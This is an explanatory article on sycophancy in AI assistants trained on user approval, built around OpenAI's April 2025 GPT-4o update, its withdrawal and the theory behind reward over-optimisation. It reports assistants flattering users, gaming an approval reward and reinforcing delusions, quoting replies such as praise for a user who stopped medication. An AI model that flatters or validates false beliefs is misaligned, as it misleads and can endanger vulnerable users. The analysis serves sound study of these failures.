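# Harms from helpful AI assistants trained to satisfy their users

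## How assistants are trained on approval, and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The companies that make these programs measure helpfulness partly by whether people like the answers. This usually works, but an assistant trained on approval may tell people something false or unwise when that would please them. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs, plans or self-image beyond what the evidence supports.

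Some sycophancy does little damage. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who solve problems with a chatbot's help, gives the example of a model agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user says so. The same behavior could do a great deal of damage in a conversation about whether to stop taking psychiatric medication, even without an attacker, an ill-intentioned user or a hidden aim on the model's part.

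Arguments about this kind of harm often cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company then published a long account of what had gone wrong, including details that outsiders seldom see, such as which tests it had run and why it had launched the update anyway.

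### How developers make a chat assistant

Developers first pre-train a large neural network on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then moves on to state governors, executive orders and a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

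In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a curated set of questions with good answers, written by people or existing models. It learns the format of a helpful reply from these examples.

Approval becomes part of training in the third stage, reinforcement learning. The model now writes its own responses to a prompt instead of being shown a right answer by developers. A scoring procedure rates the responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

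People cannot rate millions of responses by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate their judgements. Raters look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$, and developers fit it to the raters' choices, usually by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

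where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Nothing in it refers to truth, or to the rater's long-term interests. A response earns a high score by resembling responses that raters picked, whatever their reasons for picking them.

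A second term usually holds the model back. In Lambert's notation, slightly simplified, training maximises

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is the reward minus a penalty for how far the probabilities that the model assigns to different responses have drifted from those of the model it started as. A larger $\lambda$ means less optimisation pressure, that is, a weaker push towards high-reward responses.

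Developers need the penalty because the reward is only a measurable proxy for what they actually want. Optimising a proxy a little tends to improve the real goal as well, but under heavy optimisation the two diverge. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and connects it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This gap appeared even though both reward models came from the same pool of comparisons, and the gap between what a rater prefers in the moment and what is good for a user over several months is presumably larger.

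Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at the task its developers set, but the task is slightly wrong. Specification failure is the usual term for cases where a system does what its training objective rewards, but the objective does not capture what the designers wanted.

Commercial assistants are trained on more than one reward. OpenAI's post on the April update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes rewarding answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and for being liked by users. The last of these is an approval signal, meaning any measure of how much users or raters like a response. Examples include a click on the thumbs-up button, a choice between two answers shown side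 by side and, less directly, a user's return the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices.

When training combines several rewards, their weights matter as much as the rewards themselves. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a made-up example with a simple weighted average shows the effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on a reward for accuracy and 0.4 on a reward that predicts thumbs-up clicks. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up reward has a fifth of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If it has half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The order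 flips once the thumbs-up reward has more than 37.5% of the weight, even if the accuracy reward itself is unchanged.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI says something close to this happened in April 2025. The company had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had since released five major updates aimed at its personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many small training changes that engineers had tested separately, and the company did not always know how the combination affected the model's manner. In its release notes for an August 2024 update, OpenAI wrote that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet spell out how the responses differed.

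The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (the feature that carries details from earlier conversations into later ones) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This was understandable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

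It is a little unclear whether this use of the thumbs data was new. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the longer post on his blog, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years (Willison, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which has the same title as OpenAI's post). Yet OpenAI's shorter post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models to apply its guidelines. Perhaps the clicks had served some other purpose in training before OpenAI made them a separate reward, but the company has not explained this.

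OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. In that day's release notes, it said that "subtle changes" made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Complaints started over the weekend. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, as a quick remedy. On Monday 28 April it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published the shorter explanation on Tuesday and the longer one on 2 May.

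The replies users posted that weekend ranged from silly to alarming. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a person who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former technologists from US enforcement agencies wrote for policymakers, includes more alarming replies. When a user reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Lambert cites an exchange in which a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

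These last two are examples of delusion reinforcement, in which responses confirm or elaborate a fixed false belief that the user holds or is forming. The press later used the term "AI psychosis" for delusions or psychotic episodes linked to chatbot use, though it is not a diagnosis. The examples here are screenshots and anecdotes. People post the most striking replies they get, and some were provoking the model on purpose, so the collection shows what the update could produce but not how often it did. OpenAI did not dispute the general picture, and described not only flattery but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

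The evidence on what caused the flattery is weaker than most retellings suggest. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that teams examined the update's components and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts broadly agree, but both rely on information from OpenAI. The Georgetown brief quotes the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour, so some of the flattery may have come from written instructions rather than from the reward. OpenAI's first fix also changed the system prompt, but this is weak evidence that the prompt was the cause, because a new instruction can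 restrain a tendency that came from training.

There is also the matter of what the company rolled back to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote during the episode that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, a remark that Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the other offender as the version of late March, known inside the company as GG, and GG was the version OpenAI restored. It had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose, and GPT-4o in one form or another stayed available until 2026. If GG was already too agreeable, then a reward that arrived with the April update cannot be the whole explanation. It made an existing tendency worse. (Whether optimising for approval reliably produces agreement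 is a question for controlled experiments, which one company's bad week cannot replace.)

### What the checks before launch had found

Safety testers choose what to look for based on a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm, how, and to whom. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the GPT-4o update, sets out Google DeepMind's threat model for advanced AI. It concentrates on harm from malicious users and harm from the AI itself. Misuse is harm that a person intends and carries out with an AI system's help, as when a hacker gets assistance with an attack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment, in the narrow sense, means that a system pursues its own goals against its developers' intentions. Shah and colleagues describe it as the system knowingly causing harm the developer did not intend.

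Many writers use "misalignment" more broadly, for any gap between how a system behaves and what its designers intended. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, tell the assistant "don't be sycophantic" and ask it to act as a firm sounding board and not simply dole out praise. By that standard the April model was misaligned in the broad sense, and Lambert uses it as an example of misalignment for that reason. Nobody has shown that it was misaligned in the narrow sense, though even that is somewhat arguable, because Shah and colleagues extend "knowingly" to include an instinctive bias that a model has learned in training. The Model Spec also complicates the idea of a specification failure, because OpenAI had written down the right goal in English. The combined rewards did not match that goal, and no test compared the two.

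OpenAI checked candidate updates in four ways. The first was offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Testing for sycophancy was already technically possible. The rival company Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the Georgetown brief links to two public collections of test questions that anyone could have run.

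OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company wrote that they were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". For models that might be at the frontier of capability, it also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and brought in red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave. It tested answers in high-stakes situations where the user means no harm, such as questions about suicide or health, but these examples do not cover a user who announces a divine mission. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception more to track progress than to block a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the few candidates in the final round, which included the version OpenAI had to withdraw, were those with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations.

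Spot checks by experienced staff came closest to catching the problem. In these "vibe checks", as OpenAI calls them, people who know the Model Spec well talk to the model at length and judge whether it responds as it should. Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on exactly what they said. OpenAI wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. The New York Times, drawing on interviews with employees, reported that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the candidate too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. The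 two accounts may both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new model while the rest keep the old one. The company compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The candidate, which staff called HH, did very well. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A company spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people come back to things that are useful. That is reasonable, but people also come back to things that flatter them, and the rate of return does not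 distinguish between the two.

The A/B test had a deeper weakness as a safeguard because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up clicks, which engineers had also used in training the model. A model that had become too agreeable through training on approval would be expected to do well on such a test. The good result showed that the optimisation had worked, but gave almost no evidence about whether it had gone too far. The offline evaluations might have provided an independent check, but none of them covered excessive agreeableness, so only the expert testers provided one.

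OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' sense that something was wrong. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote on 2 May. Willison also thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks. The decision is partly understandable, because a company that held back every release that some tester found slightly off would release very little, and before a launch, vague unease is hard to distinguish from a matter of taste. Still, sycophancy was a known risk, the Model Spec prohibited it, and testers whose job was to notice such problems had sensed that something was wrong.

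### What OpenAI promised, and the question it left open

OpenAI's most consequential promise was to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as blocking concerns in its safety review. It said it would hold back a model based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgements even when A/B results looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, check models more closely against the Model Spec, and in some cases let volunteers try a version in an "alpha" phase before general release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. OpenAI conceded that it had been slow to notice a change in how people used ChatGPT. They were seeking deeply personal advice to an extent the company had not seen a year earlier, and this use had not been a primary focus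 of its safety work. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The company did not promise to stop using approval as a reward. In the shorter post, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That is probably an improvement, since some users who enjoy flattery at first will later regret it. But someone who has come to depend on an assistant's agreement, or who has built a false belief with its help, may stay very satisfied for a long time. The Georgetown brief noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

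Nearly everyone accepts this outline of events, but they disagree about what it is an example of. One interpretation is that the reward was at fault. The Georgetown brief uses the term "reward hacking", in which a system exploits the feedback mechanism to collect superficial approval. The term fits imperfectly, because in the clearest cases of reward hacking a model finds a glitch, such as a rare token that raises the reward model's score when the model repeats it. Here, the thumbs-up clicks accurately recorded that users were pleased, and OpenAI had chosen to reward pleasing them. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) concluded that a real fix would require substantial changes to how companies across the industry develop and train models.

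Another reading is that the reward was an ordinary engineering error, of a kind that will always happen, and that the serious failure was in the safety checks, which missed it because they were built around hostile users. Others focus on the launch decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay published two days after OpenAI's longer post, Lambert (2025) called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem". The Georgetown brief discusses it in the context of a year of departures from OpenAI's safety teams and reported cuts in testing time, though it does not show that any of the cuts affected this launch. But OpenAI made a business judgement when it put user return rates ahead of its testers' doubts, and people who see the episode that way tend to use the language of defective products.

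A sceptic could still point out that the record shows a badly behaved model and some disturbing screenshots, but contains no measurement of harm to anyone from the few days the update was live. OpenAI wrote only that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns". What a company should fix depends on what kind of failure this was. It may need to change the training objective, what it tests for, or how it decides to release a model, or perhaps less than the outcry implied.

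## The view that this is a failure to specify the right goal

The simplest explanation of the April update is that training succeeded in making GPT-4o give replies that users liked, but users do not always benefit from replies they like. On this view, sycophancy is an ordinary case of the alignment problem, in which a system becomes very good at pursuing the goal its developers gave it, but the goal is wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts that cannot cover every eventuality, and defines an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned.

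The definition is almost too broad, because any reward a computer can calculate will differ from people's true welfare in some situations. The important question is when that difference causes harm, and researchers have developed a fair amount of theory about it.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who introduced RLHF, described the general worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose you want to convince Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many messages and repeat the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result tells you whether you have succeeded. Christiano argues that persuading people is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. Likewise, reducing their feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge, and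 improving their reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live a good life. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and how well we can pursue the others, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that has a score.

These pairs describe chatbots well, although Christiano was writing about whole societies, in which companies, police forces and legislatures chase easily measured targets. He expected people to cope for a while by noticing bad proxies, improving them and adding ad hoc restrictions. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, which fits that early period.

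*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a formal model, which the forecast in Christiano's post lacks. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises with each of them. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine then raises the proxy step by step, and nothing else affects its choices.

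Their worked example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same formulas work for a chat assistant. In the table below, the labels and the path are invented, and the proxy counts only pleasantness and fluency.

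| Stage of training | Pleasantness | Fluency | Accuracy | User's own judgement | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, the assistant is accurate but barely readable, and training on the proxy improves it. After the middle row, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 and utility loses 1.86. A developer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement throughout.

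Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is quite general. If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could still trade some of it for a higher score. Those lowest values may be tolerable, but optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good must be closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough.

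Diminishing returns are enough to meet the boundedness condition, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of the attribute and $C$ measures the use of resources. This is roughly how much utility you get from spending a little more on that attribute, and it has to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Compliments plausibly behave like this: the hundredth is worth less than the first. The table is a mild case, because accuracy cannot fall below zero there. A real user's savings, friendships or grip on reality may have much further to fall.

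It is less clear how much of this applies to real assistants. The theorem concerns endless optimisation of a fixed proxy, whereas developers stop training, penalise drift from the starting model and change their rewards every few months. It also assumes that the proxy omits some attributes entirely. OpenAI did reward correctness, so accuracy was underweighted rather than missing, though nothing in its published list of rewards tracks how users fare over the following months. Finally, the theorem requires a real trade-off between attributes. A reply can be both warm and accurate, but it cannot both endorse a false belief and correct it. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect harm from enough optimisation, but it does not establish how much optimisation that takes.

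More hopefully, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that utility keeps improving if a person keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment, and the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. But the person has to see the state of the world and judge it soundly. That is hard if the good effects of a conversation take months to appear, and harder still if the conversation affects the person's judgement.

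### Benefit arrives late

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper for a machine learning conference, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with the delay between a conversation and its effects. They accept approval as a training signal for coding or summarising, where the user can usually tell at once whether the answer is good. They object to its use for advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions. The outcomes that matter there include less regret, progress towards a goal and more accurate beliefs, which appear days or weeks after the conversation and may go unmeasured.

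Reinforcement learning handles delayed outcomes badly. If a user has 200 exchanges with an assistant over a month and ends up regretting a decision, it is hard to tell which replies training should discourage. This credit-assignment problem gets worse as the delay grows, because feedback becomes rarer and noisier. A click after each reply has neither drawback. Training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, so a developer who sincerely wants to improve people's lives can still end up optimising for users' immediate reactions. Anderson and colleagues add that commercial incentives also encourage this, since retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued conversation even when the user would be better off talking less.

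In one of their examples, a user repeatedly asks for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals, and the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. A rater who sees that answer alone would be right to approve it. Over several weeks, though, the same answer can delay an honest look at the situation, and raters who judge only single replies never penalise that delay.

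A related paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), suggests that even a small error in the reward can lead a system to pursue the wrong goal. It considers rewards that give some credit for reaching a stepping stone as well as for reaching the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a big reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. Staying at the stepping stone earns a small reward at every step, which gives a higher average, so a system that maximises average reward stays there indefinitely. This is only an analogy for chatbots, but a close one. Feeling reassured is often a step towards making a difficult phone call. If the ratings reward the feeling, a conversation that keeps reassuring the user can score higher than one that ends because the user has gone to make the call.

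Anderson and colleagues explain the mechanism better than they support it with evidence. They did not run an experiment comparing training on immediate approval with training on later outcomes, and their accounts of users who spiral into delusion come from press reports. They acknowledge that following people up for weeks produces noisy data and raises privacy concerns, but they still think it is better than relying on engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits.

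Their proposed alternative, an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, would need its own measurements. They suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside outcomes specific to each decision. However, reported life satisfaction is on Christiano's list of things that are easy to measure and easy to confuse with the real goal, so a later measurement would still be a proxy, though probably a better one.

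### When the conversation changes the user

Waiting longer for a person's verdict helps only if that person judges fairly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the system can change the person judging it. Standard theory gives a person one fixed reward function. The paper replaces it with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and therefore how the person rates what comes next.

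Their simplest case concerns a man called Bob and a system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100. Now let the system maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each made at the time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps the system takes into account, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the system's action at step $t$. The first exposure lowers the total by 100, the second brings it back to zero, and from the third step on it is positive and keeps growing. Even with honest ratings throughout, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert Bob, though he would never have agreed to this at the start.

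Relying only on Bob's original preferences would not always fix this. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie was going to question them later. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help either, because someone whose preferences have become locked in will express them again.

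Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some reward influence that people would not want. Others restrict the AI so much that in many cases its best policy is to do nothing. One such rule allows only actions that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction. The mathematics alone cannot distinguish good influence from bad, since the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a student who dreads a subject and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

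OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction looks less reassuring in this light. A longer horizon does expose some delayed harms. Clickbait, for instance, attracts clicks at once but erodes trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. But a longer horizon also makes slow forms of influence possible, because it rewards effects that take time to appear.

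The theory fits some kinds of training better than others. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles an objective based only on the person's final state of mind, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. But they also list RLHF under objectives that ignore the future, so the match is loose. When hired raters compare single replies, the training doesn't reward gradually changing a user over several weeks. Training on clicks from real users is closer to Bob's situation. People who have grown used to praise from one version of an assistant rate its replies, and the developer trains the next version on those ratings. Finding out whether this has shifted anyone's preferences would take empirical evidence, and Carroll and colleagues work only with toy examples.

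The goal can go wrong in three places, and an example can help tell them apart. Suppose a user shows an assistant a home-made theory of physics, the assistant calls it a breakthrough, and the user clicks thumbs-up.

- If a physicist reading over the user's shoulder would have marked the reply as wrong, training measured the wrong quantity, approval instead of accuracy.
- If the user would come to regret the reply after a month and a few rejection letters, training measured too soon.
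- If after a month the user is more convinced than ever, and more grateful, the conversation has changed the preferences by which the user rates it.

Expert raters would help with the problem of measuring the wrong thing, and follow-up surveys would help with the problem of measuring at the wrong time. Neither fully solves the problem of an assistant changing what its users want. A survey would record the user's gratitude for the change, and an expert would first have to decide whether to judge the assistant by the user's old preferences or the new ones.

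### Whether "specification failure" is the right name

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) complicates the argument so far by distinguishing faulty automatic tests from reward models fitted to human choices. Developers can train a model to write code by rewarding it for passing automatic tests. If broken code passes, the tests have failed to separate it from working code, which the paper calls a specification failure. A reward model fitted to human choices is meant to predict what people prefer. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, a perfectly accurate reward model will give those replies higher scores. The paper therefore treats sycophancy as a feature of the preferences, not a failure of reward modelling.

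More data and a larger model would help if the reward model were making mistakes about what raters prefer, but if it has learned their taste correctly, more data will only make it match that taste more closely.

The fault may lie with the raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might reward agreement over truth. A rater may find the agreeable reply kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the reply that sounds right. If the shared belief matters much, they conjecture, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They have not tested this, but it is relevant to ChatGPT, where a thumbs-up click comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

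Working conditions could also distort the ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained stress may start to reward different things, such as quick and intense emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their ratings would shift in the same direction, and averaging over more raters would not remove the bias. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it. Most public evidence on strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from comparing chatbot replies.

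It seems unfair to blame the raters, though. They would be at fault if someone had asked them to judge accuracy and they had judged charm instead, but ChatGPT's users had no such instructions, and it was OpenAI that turned their clicks into a reward.

Others object to using preferences at all. The essay *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2025, calls the behaviour "a structural problem with RLHF". It argues that people like praise and dislike criticism, so a system that follows their reactions will lose touch with reality and cause some of them to do the same. The essay recommends methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. A commenter objected that OpenAI already used something similar and the problem had not stopped. Others replied that the company had applied it to its reasoning models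 but not, as far as they knew, to GPT-4o. The most useful point in the exchange was that the criteria matter more than the technique. An AI judge will reproduce the human taste for flattery if it predicts what humans would like, but might not if it applies a rule against flattery.

"Specification failure" is still a fair name if the specification includes everything the developers decide about what to reward: whose judgment to collect, when to collect it, and how much weight to give it. Under that definition, a preference for agreement is still the wrong target even if the reward model learned it correctly, and the developers chose that target. The name is misleading if readers take it to mean that the reward model has a bug a more careful engineer could find. It also applies only to the reward, because OpenAI's written guidelines had already ruled out sycophancy.

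A rival diagnosis is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal anyway. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe the standard example, a video game called CoinRun, in *Institutional AI*. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained agents still skilfully avoided every obstacle, but they ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. A chatbot could similarly learn to be agreeable if raters rewarded good advice and the good advice in the training data happened to be agreeable. One way to check is to score a flattering reply and an honest one with the reward model. If the flattering reply scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the honest reply scores higher and the assistant flatters people anyway, it has learned something its developers did not reward.

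### A warning about more capable AI, or a bad product decision

*AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025) treats these cases as evidence that developers cannot control what they train. It is an online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky are concerned that chatbots feed delusions while being able to explain why that is wrong, and that they keep doing it while their developers try to stop them. They say explicitly that the size of the harm is not their point.

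They ask the reader to imagine a man called John, who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is dangerous, and then tells his vulnerable friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. They argue that John would not be excused because his friends were already fragile or because he is helpful to most people, and that nobody should give him a great deal of power. They also mention a man whose delusions had grown in conversation with one chatbot and who recovered partly by asking a second one, which immediately identified the claims as baseless. When New York Times journalists tested the second chatbot, it began to behave like the first.

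In Christiano's account, developers get what they measure. Soares and Yudkowsky instead write that "you don't get what you train for", and that training produces brittle stand-ins for the intended goal. The April update fits Christiano's account better, since OpenAI rewarded approval and got more of it. The better evidence for Soares and Yudkowsky came later. They could still point to flattery from ChatGPT in August, although OpenAI had withdrawn the update in April.

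The obvious reply is that OpenAI could have done better and chose not to. The system prompt of 25 April, which Soares and Yudkowsky themselves reproduce, included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Three days later the company replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" as early as 2021, but the company still put performance metrics ahead of its staff's doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the withdrawal, blames lapses in quality control. The software engineer Sean Goedecke calls sycophancy the first "dark pattern" in language models, a term for designs that steer users against their own interests. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* explains the commercial motive, which is that friendliness drives engagement and revenue.

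Some evidence also suggests that developers have more control than Soares and Yudkowsky allow. *AI induced psychosis: a shallow investigation*, a set of tests posted on the Alignment Forum, found that models differ in how they respond to delusional users, which suggests that training choices make a difference. OpenAI reported that, on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It added that such reductions can lower user satisfaction. The company seems to have kept control and to be choosing how much satisfaction to give up for less sycophancy.

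Soares and Yudkowsky expected improvements of this kind. They think there is a decent chance that companies will mostly suppress the behaviour, but that this would hide the symptom without fixing the cause. They may be right, but their claim is hard to test because it fits whether the problem persists or disappears. A better test is whether a fix still works in situations that nobody trained for, such as a very long conversation about an unfamiliar delusion. The second chatbot's lapse is some evidence for their view.

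The product explanation does not refute the proxy argument, since a company that judges its updates by how often users return is also using a proxy. But it does weaken the inference from "they did not stop it" to "they could not have stopped it". Anderson and colleagues also doubt that product design alone can solve the problem. They argue that if training continues to favour short-term approval, instructions and interface features will keep working against that training and may become less effective over time.

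For more capable systems, much depends on whether people can still recognise a bad result. In April 2025, strangers could see at once from screenshots that the replies were absurd. In the discussion under his post, Christiano imagines systems trained to produce outcomes that people rate as acceptable, and expects that when things go seriously wrong, the outcomes will still look fine to the raters. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

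## The view that safety work must cover harm without an attacker

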